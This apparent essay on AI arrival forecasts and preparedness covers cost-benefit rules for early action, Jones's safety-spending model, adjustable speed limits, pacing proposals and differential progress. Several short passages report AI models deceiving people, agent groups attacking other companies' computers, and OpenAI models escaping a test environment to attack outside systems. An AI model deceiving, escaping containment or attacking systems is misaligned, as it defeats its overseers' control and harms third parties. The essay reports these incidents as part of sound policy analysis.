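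Some campaigners think arrival dates get too much attention. One who wants to pause AI development argued on a forum that people abandon projects that would peak in 2029 and then spend months looking for faster ones, which tend to be worse. On this view, a good plan shouldn't change every time a forecast does. Someone replied that forecasts have helped to persuade governments that had not considered early arrival. Both points can be right, since a forecast that moves from 2031 to 2029 may matter little to someone who is already preparing but a great deal to a minister who had assumed 2060.

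### Very small chances of very large losses

The rule is awkward because D has no upper limit. If q is one in a million, r is one in a thousand and D is a trillion, the average saving is still 1,000. Anyone who counts all possible future generations in D can therefore justify almost any project that has some chance of preventing extinction. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

The argument from pace doesn't need such small chances. Even Erdil, one of the more sceptical forecasters, gives a 20 per cent chance of expert-beating AI before 2029. D can also include harms short of extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster 70 per cent, that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Such an event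 would be far less severe than extinction, and these forecasts are little evidence of how probable extinction is, but the loss is likely and preparation could reduce it.

A very small number is more likely to appear in r. One official or one charity may have only a tiny chance of changing how general AI turns out, and an enormous D can make that chance look decisive. A useful check is whether the project is still worthwhile when only people alive today are counted. If it isn't, the case for it depends on how much weight future generations should have, which evidence about the pace of AI can't settle.

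### Other uses of attention

Money and attention given to general AI can't be used elsewhere, so k has to include what they would have achieved there. If a health ministry could use the same staff to prevent losses of 3 from pandemics, then k is 3, and preparing for general AI isn't worthwhile if it would save only 2. Preparation that is useful whether or not general AI arrives, such as better computer security in hospitals, has a much lower k and may be worth starting even if q is small.

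### False alarms

If a forecast fails, people may ignore the next one. Ord expects this to happen in 2027 to people who discussed the *AI 2027* scenario, because many newspapers reported it as a precise prediction. In the discussion of his essay, one reader argued that *AI 2027* should have used 2029 or 2030 instead. A co-author of the scenario replied that 2027 was a plausible year and that the team had been open about their uncertainty. *AI 2027* was open about it, but most people did not hear that part.

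The rule can include this loss. Suppose a false alarm would lower the chance that governments heed a later warning from 60 to 50 per cent, and that heeding it would save 10. The false alarm would then cause an expected loss of 1. Adding that to k in the illustration would double k to 2, which equals the saving.

Failing to warn people can also do harm. In 1976, the French authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people from around the La Soufrière volcano in Guadeloupe for months, and the major eruption that some scientists feared never came. The evacuation was expensive and unpopular, but everyone could go home afterwards. In 1985, Colombian officials did not evacuate the town of Armero in time, although a hazard map showed that it was in danger from the Nevado del Ruiz volcano, and mudflows killed more than 20,000 people in the area.

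Much preparation also doesn't require alarming people. A government can train AI specialists without announcing that general AI will arrive in 2027, just as it can train firefighters without predicting a fire. People risk their credibility mainly when they give a confident date, which the evidence doesn't support.

### What waiting can teach

The strongest reason to wait is that people learn how to prepare. Anyone designing detailed safeguards in 2016 would have planned for AI very different from today's language models. The rule as it stands ignores this by assuming that later work would be no better than early work.

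Suppose instead that work done now would prevent losses of 10, and that the same work would prevent losses of 15 if people first spent two years learning about the technology. If q is the chance that the delay leaves too little time, waiting prevents losses of 15 × (1 − q) on average. When q is 0.2, this is 12, so waiting is better, even though starting now was better in the earlier example with the same q. Here, starting now is better only if q is above one-third.

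This is a good argument for delaying work that depends on technical details. It is weaker for work that doesn't, such as training officials or agreeing who would have authority in an emergency. People also learn by trying, so two years spent building a flawed safeguard may teach them more than two years of watching.

The value of waiting can also be a reason to delay AI itself. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a study by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that found a society may do best to adopt a transformative technology later if its harms are irreversible. If it makes sense to wait for new knowledge before spending money to reduce the risk, it may also make sense to wait before taking the risk.

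### How much Jones would spend

Jones tries to quantify the choice, starting from the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output in response to a disease with a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is therefore worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. Spread over 20 years, that would justify spending roughly 5 per cent of output a year if the spending could remove the whole risk.

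Jones multiplies three numbers to get a cautious estimate of how much society should spend on safety. He assumes that 1 per cent more spending would reduce the risk by at least 0.01 per cent of its size, that the risk of extinction is 1 per cent, and that an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The result, 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, is 1.8 per cent. This is the ratio of safety spending to consumption, which is close to the share of output that society should spend.

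His full model allows for diminishing returns and has a one-off extinction risk of 1 per cent in ten years' time. Unlimited spending could remove half of that risk, and spending equal to a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year until the danger comes, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. This calculation counts only the interests of people alive today. Giving some weight to one future generation as large as the present population raises the best spending rate to 29.5 per cent.

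Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges, including extinction risks between zero and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output. It was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs and zero in about 33 per cent.

Even a risk of extinction doesn't justify unlimited safety spending in Jones's model, because he gives each life a finite value and leaves out future generations. By his approximation, the first dollar of safety spending in his main case prevents about three dollars' worth of expected harm. If the risk were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the first dollar would prevent only about 30 cents' worth, and the best policy would be to spend nothing. Spending nothing is also best if the risk stays at 1 per cent but spending is five times less effective.

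A second estimate is higher but measures something different. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) estimates how much consumption society would give up each year, for ever, to be certain of avoiding an AI catastrophe. The figure is at least 10 per cent, even if the risk is as low as Yann LeCun believes. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world's underinvestment in AI safety is "colossal". But their figure measures the value of certain safety, which is not available at that price. Deciding how much to spend would also require an estimate of how much safety the money would buy.

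Jones includes that estimate, but his values for it are assumptions. His average of 8.1 per cent would have been very different if he had drawn from a range in which most safety spending achieved little. It is also doubtful that anyone could spend such sums well at short notice, because one per cent of American output is nearly $300 billion a year and few people know how to make AI safer. The model also doesn't compare starting now with waiting for evidence, since everyone in it knows when the danger will come.

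In Jones's model, society should spend 16.9 per cent of output a year on reducing the risk if the danger is five years away, and 10.2 per cent if it is 20 years away, with the other numbers unchanged. The share of the risk that spending can remove matters more. If it is 80 per cent, society should spend 20.8 per cent a year, and if it is 20 per cent, only 5.9 per cent. Jones didn't test dates 50 or 100 years away, which Ord's distribution includes. But if the danger is within 20 years, a government that used this model would gain more from finding out which safeguards work than from a better forecast of the date.

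## What would taking general AI seriously require?

People who accept the argument from pace can prepare for general AI, limit how fast it develops, try to get protective technology before dangerous technology, or make society better able to survive mistakes. Early preparation relies mainly on premise 4, since there would be no hurry with enough warning. The other responses rely mainly on premise 2, because mistakes that people could easily correct would hardly justify a speed limit or a new defence. These responses differ in how much they need premise 3, the possibility of early arrival. A pause next year makes sense only if general AI may be close, but hospitals need protection from cyberattacks whether general AI comes in 2027 or 2060.

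### Problems that can wait

Some people think we should work on AI's goals now and leave all other preparation for later. They argue that if a superintelligent AI has bad goals, it will take over and our other preparations will be useless. If it has good goals, it can solve our other problems better than we can. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. Chemists who search for new drugs by hand will have achieved little if AI soon does the same search far faster. Nanotechnology will probably come late enough for advanced AI to help manage it, though MacAskill and Moorhouse would like a few people to study it now.

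People can't leave a problem for future AI to solve if the problem arrives first. For example, a small group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country. That group would then control the more capable AI that came later, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

The best chance to deal with some other problems comes well before they arrive. AI researchers could influence reckless companies by refusing to work for them, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs. According to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies used some of it in July 2026, when they signed a letter asking their government to support an international effort to develop ways of "pacing" automated AI development.

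Early decisions can also set precedents. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by about 2027, and the last important one has been in force for nearly 60 years. If the next one lasts as long, it may still govern space mining when robots can do it on an enormous scale.

Time lags are another reason to start early. The president Americans elect in 2028 will serve until January 2033, however much AI changes in the meantime. Officials also need time to learn, because a minister who has never thought about AI might not understand or trust its advice. Governments can shorten this lag by changing their own rules, since American and British civil servants who work on sensitive matters can't currently use the most powerful models easily.

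MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest agreeing in advance on a trigger point that would mark the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. This would be an attempt to create the fire alarm that Yudkowsky said was missing. But METR had trouble applying Anthropic's threshold, and people would probably argue about this trigger too, unless they had also agreed on who would decide whether it had been reached.

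### An adjustable speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how a government should regulate a company whose technology may turn out to be either good or dangerous. People learn about the technology by scaling it up, as when a company releases a product to a million users and sees what they do with it. They also learn by waiting, as when a side effect takes years to appear. In this model, scaling up is risky because nobody can undo it, while waiting delays the benefits.

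The company is more willing to take risks than society is, either because it keeps more of the gains or because it suffers less of the harm. It may also know more than the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an adaptive speed limit gives society the best worst-case guarantee. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as new information arrives. The company faces no penalty while it stays below the cap.

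The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. If the company knows no more than the regulator, it goes as fast as the cap allows, and society does as well as it would under direct control. No other rule can guarantee a better result, because the company might know nothing extra. If the company knows more, it may go slower, perhaps because its own tests found a problem. A company that likes risk more than society does will hold back only when society would want it to, so its caution does no harm.

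Of the rules with the best worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon halfway. If the regulator had such a reason, a company might behave differently in the hope of getting a softer rule later. But the rule with the best worst-case guarantee need not give the best average result. A regulator who knew exactly how the company learned might do better with another rule.

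The proof also assumes a regulator who can see how far the company has scaled up and enforce the cap completely. It includes only one company, so no foreign rival can ignore the cap and overtake it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the cap, who should decide and how to enforce it. These are the hardest questions for AI, so the result is a good reason to prefer an adjustable cap to a fixed one, but not evidence that any government could run one.

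Economists had previously studied only one kind of learning at a time. In Acemoglu and Lensman's work, people learn by waiting, which favours slow adoption when harms are irreversible. In a 2025 paper by Joshua Gans, people learn by using the technology, so delaying adoption also delays the discovery of harms. That can favour faster adoption, especially if people can withdraw the technology when they find a problem.

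Whether having more users reveals a harm sooner depends on the kind of harm. If a fault appears about once in every million hours of use, 1,000 people who each use the product for an hour a day will find it in about 2.7 years, while 100,000 people will find it in ten days. But if a harm appears five years after a person starts using the product, having 100,000 users rather than 1,000 won't reveal it any sooner, and a hundred times as many people will suffer. AI can do both kinds of harm. Developers discovered by running groups of AI agents that such groups could attack other companies' computers, but a gradual loss of skills among people who rely on AI might take years to notice.

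### How to use the extra time

A slowdown also gives people time to make AI safer, if they know how. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By September 2026 he thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, since models could by then deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, and researchers could study how they did it.

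In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project offers four ways for the American government to slow AI down:

- stop all work on more capable models for a while
- make companies spend at least 70 per cent of their computing power on customers and 25 per cent on published safety research
- ban companies from using models less than about nine months old for AI research
- cap the existential risk that each company may cause, for example at 1 per cent a month.

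The group prefers the last option in principle, because companies could still move fast whenever they could do so safely. It is also the hardest to carry out, because independent assessors would have to estimate a risk that nobody knows how to measure, while the companies pressed them to estimate low. A risk of 1 per cent a month is also very high to allow. American aviation rules permit at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

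Whether such a cap is practical depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger. The economist Li Gan calculates this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), using the AI Futures Project's guesses about the danger. In his scenario, the most advanced model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows without safety research, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. With all of the company's computing power, they need 2.9 months for each halving, or about 17 months in total. Development would take 18 months at full speed, and the government can delay it by another 12 before a rival catches up, for a total of 30 months.

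The safety research would take 17 months, which fits within the 30 months available. But nobody has measured how productive safety research is. If it were only half as productive as assumed, it would take 34 months, and the government would have to accept either more danger or more delay.

In Li Gan's scenario, computing power grows fourfold a year, so a company that spends the first year on safety can then follow the same path of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use much of the rest for more safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this kind of plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two.

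Slowing down without doing more safety research would make things worse in this model. The company would take the same dangerous steps, so transition risk would stay the same, but state risk would rise because the world would spend longer living with each dangerous AI system.

### Pauses, bans and the British proposal

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI systems. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check developers' work. AI should serve science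 and medicine and be kept from people who would misuse it.

The announcement contains no speed limit and no penalties. Taken literally, though, its principle that people must always keep control could be stricter than a speed limit. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that today's methods for keeping AI safe fall well short, and that nobody can yet reliably show they would hold up in more capable systems. Under the principle, if nobody can show that people would control the next system, developers shouldn't build it. PoliticsHome's opinion piece *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* takes this position.

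In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a pause in AI development is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are too great. He proposes laws, including speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without people. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

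The objection about rivals is serious, but it doesn't rule out every slowdown. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and could steal from them. By its estimates, which Gan uses for his deadline, the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. So a delay of a few months might do little harm, but a country that stopped alone for five years would almost certainly lose its lead.

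A longer slowdown would need an agreement that countries could enforce. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency that would certify each country's regulation of advanced AI. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The import ban would be a strong penalty for countries that depend on imported chips, but not for those that can make their own.

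*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) raises a similar problem with strict national rules, which may drive development to countries with less oversight and delay useful inventions. For some people, the lost benefits would be as serious as the danger. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If the economic case for faster growth is right, delay would also leave the world exposed for longer to other dangers, such as nuclear war.

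The losses from a slowdown would depend on what people do with the chips they stop using for research. The Institute for Progress suggests moving them to customers, new applications and safety work, but only once automated AI research passes an agreed level of danger. Most firms use AI very little, so they could still gain a great deal from existing models. But the delay would still harm patients who need drugs that only a better model could design.

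People also disagree about who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX welcomed Amodei's September plan, but asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself when Anthropic is winning the race. OpenAI says in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic governments should decide, not any one company.

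Governments will need enough staff to evaluate new models. One proposed American framework would make companies submit new models for evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small government office. But the office couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. As the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out, the rule would be effective only if the office could keep up with every new model.

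Some people who want a slower transition would not delay its start. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that developers could improve AI software faster now, so that less room for improvement remains when AI takes over the research. The transition would start sooner but be less abrupt. This would be a bad trade if the world lost two years of preparation and the transition lasted only a few months longer, and nobody can yet predict either number well.

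### Protection before danger

Another way to make fast change safer is to change the order in which technologies arrive, by speeding up protective technology relative to dangerous technology. Nick Bostrom proposed this in 2002 under the name differential technological development, and many people now call it differential progress.

Imagine that a new way to make viruses will arrive in ten years and a defence against it in twelve, leaving the world exposed for two years. If all research became twice as fast, they would arrive after five and six years, leaving the world exposed for one. If only research on the defence became 25 per cent faster, the defence would arrive after 9.6 years, before the danger. A small speed-up in defensive research can therefore protect the world more than a large speed-up in all research. The order of arrival matters more if premise 1 is right, because general AI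 could compress those ten years into one, leaving governments no time to foresee the danger and then fund a defence.

The same research often both reduces danger and adds to it. Better surveillance could help the police find a terrorist who was making a virus, but it could also help a dictator find dissidents. A method that makes an AI follow instructions more reliably makes it safer for an honest user and more useful to a criminal. Von Neumann raised the same problem in 1955.

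The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to spend a share of their computing power on safety research and publish the results. It expects most AI research to mix safety and capability, which would make a spending rule hard to enforce by itself. If the results had to be published, a company that secretly used its safety budget to build better products would pay the whole cost but share the benefit with all its competitors. The group would start the requirement at about 5 per cent, low enough to do little harm if companies spent all of it on capability, and raise it if the rule worked.

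The rule could make safety research less relevant to a company's newest models, because the company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them. Publication would also help foreign competitors, which is a problem for a plan that depends on keeping a lead over them.

Defensive technology is easier to distinguish from offensive technology when it can only be used for defense. Wastewater tests, for example, detect viruses but don't help anyone make them. A fix for a flaw in hospital software protects the hospitals that install it, but it may also reveal the flaw to attackers before every hospital has done so.

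### What sceptics also want

Even people who doubt that general AI will suddenly transform the world recommend some preparation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor favour more technical expertise in government, reporting of AI incidents, protection for whistleblowers and better defences against known dangers such as cyberattacks. None of these measures requires predicting what AI will be able to do.

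The Institute for Progress takes a sudden acceleration more seriously, but many of its recommendations are the same. It proposes 23 measures that should have some benefit even if AI never automates AI research. They include incident reports, whistleblower protection, stronger computer security and better defences against biological threats. It also recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Jones's model often justifies spending one per cent of American output on safety, which would be about 3,500 times as much.

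Both sides of the debate over superintelligence have reason to want AI incidents reported. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and attacked other companies' systems. The institute notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar law would have required OpenAI to disclose this. People who expect superintelligence want to know about such events because they may be early signs of losing control. Sceptics can want to know for the same reason airlines investigate near misses, which is to prevent accidents.

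Winter and Bullock reach a similar position from the debate about regulation. They would avoid heavy rules for now but give governments the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. This works only if governments gain this ability before they need it, so their position also depends on premise 4.

The lists differ most over open models and competition. Narayanan and Kapoor want many developers and widely available models, so that defenders everywhere can use them. They accept that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Someone who fears an abrupt transition would prefer a few developers that a government can monitor. A government can fund hospital security without settling this disagreement, but it has to choose between restricting the most capable models and letting anyone download them.

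### Early or late

Some of these measures are useful whenever general AI arrives. Others depend heavily on the date:

| Measure | If general AI arrives within five years | If it arrives after 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security, vaccines and outbreak detection | useful | useful |
| Expert staff, incident reports and whistleblower protection | useful if work starts now | useful if governments keep them up |
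| Ban on using the newest models for AI research | useful if AI is speeding up that research | little effect until it does |
| Detailed safety rules for today's language models | useful | probably out of date |
| A pause in 2027 | may allow crucial safety research | mostly delays the benefits |
| A treaty that takes ten years to negotiate | too late | may be the most useful of all |

The measures in the first two rows are the easiest to justify under the decision rule for starting early, because their other benefits offset much of their cost. Britain's latest budget included another £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. Even if general AI is decades away, schools and hospitals will still have gained some protection from ordinary criminals.

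The effect of the ban on the newest models depends more on the speed of progress than on the date. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 3.6 months, a nine-month-old model has about a sixth of the newest one's horizon. If it doubles every seven months, the older model has about two-fifths. The rule therefore slows research most when AI is improving fastest. The AI Futures Project hopes that sceptics of rapid progress will accept the rule because they expect it to make little difference.

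A pause is much harder to justify to someone who expects general AI to arrive late. They may also share Bostrom's worry that an early pause would use up support for a later one.

A treaty has the opposite problem, but governments can do some of the preparation without knowing when general AI will arrive. The Institute for Progress wants to build and test equipment that lets countries check how others are using AI chips, including a data centre designed for such checks from the start. If general AI arrives late, negotiators will have had years to improve the equipment. If it arrives early, two frightened governments might sign a short agreement in a few weeks, but they could hardly invent a reliable way to check it that quickly.
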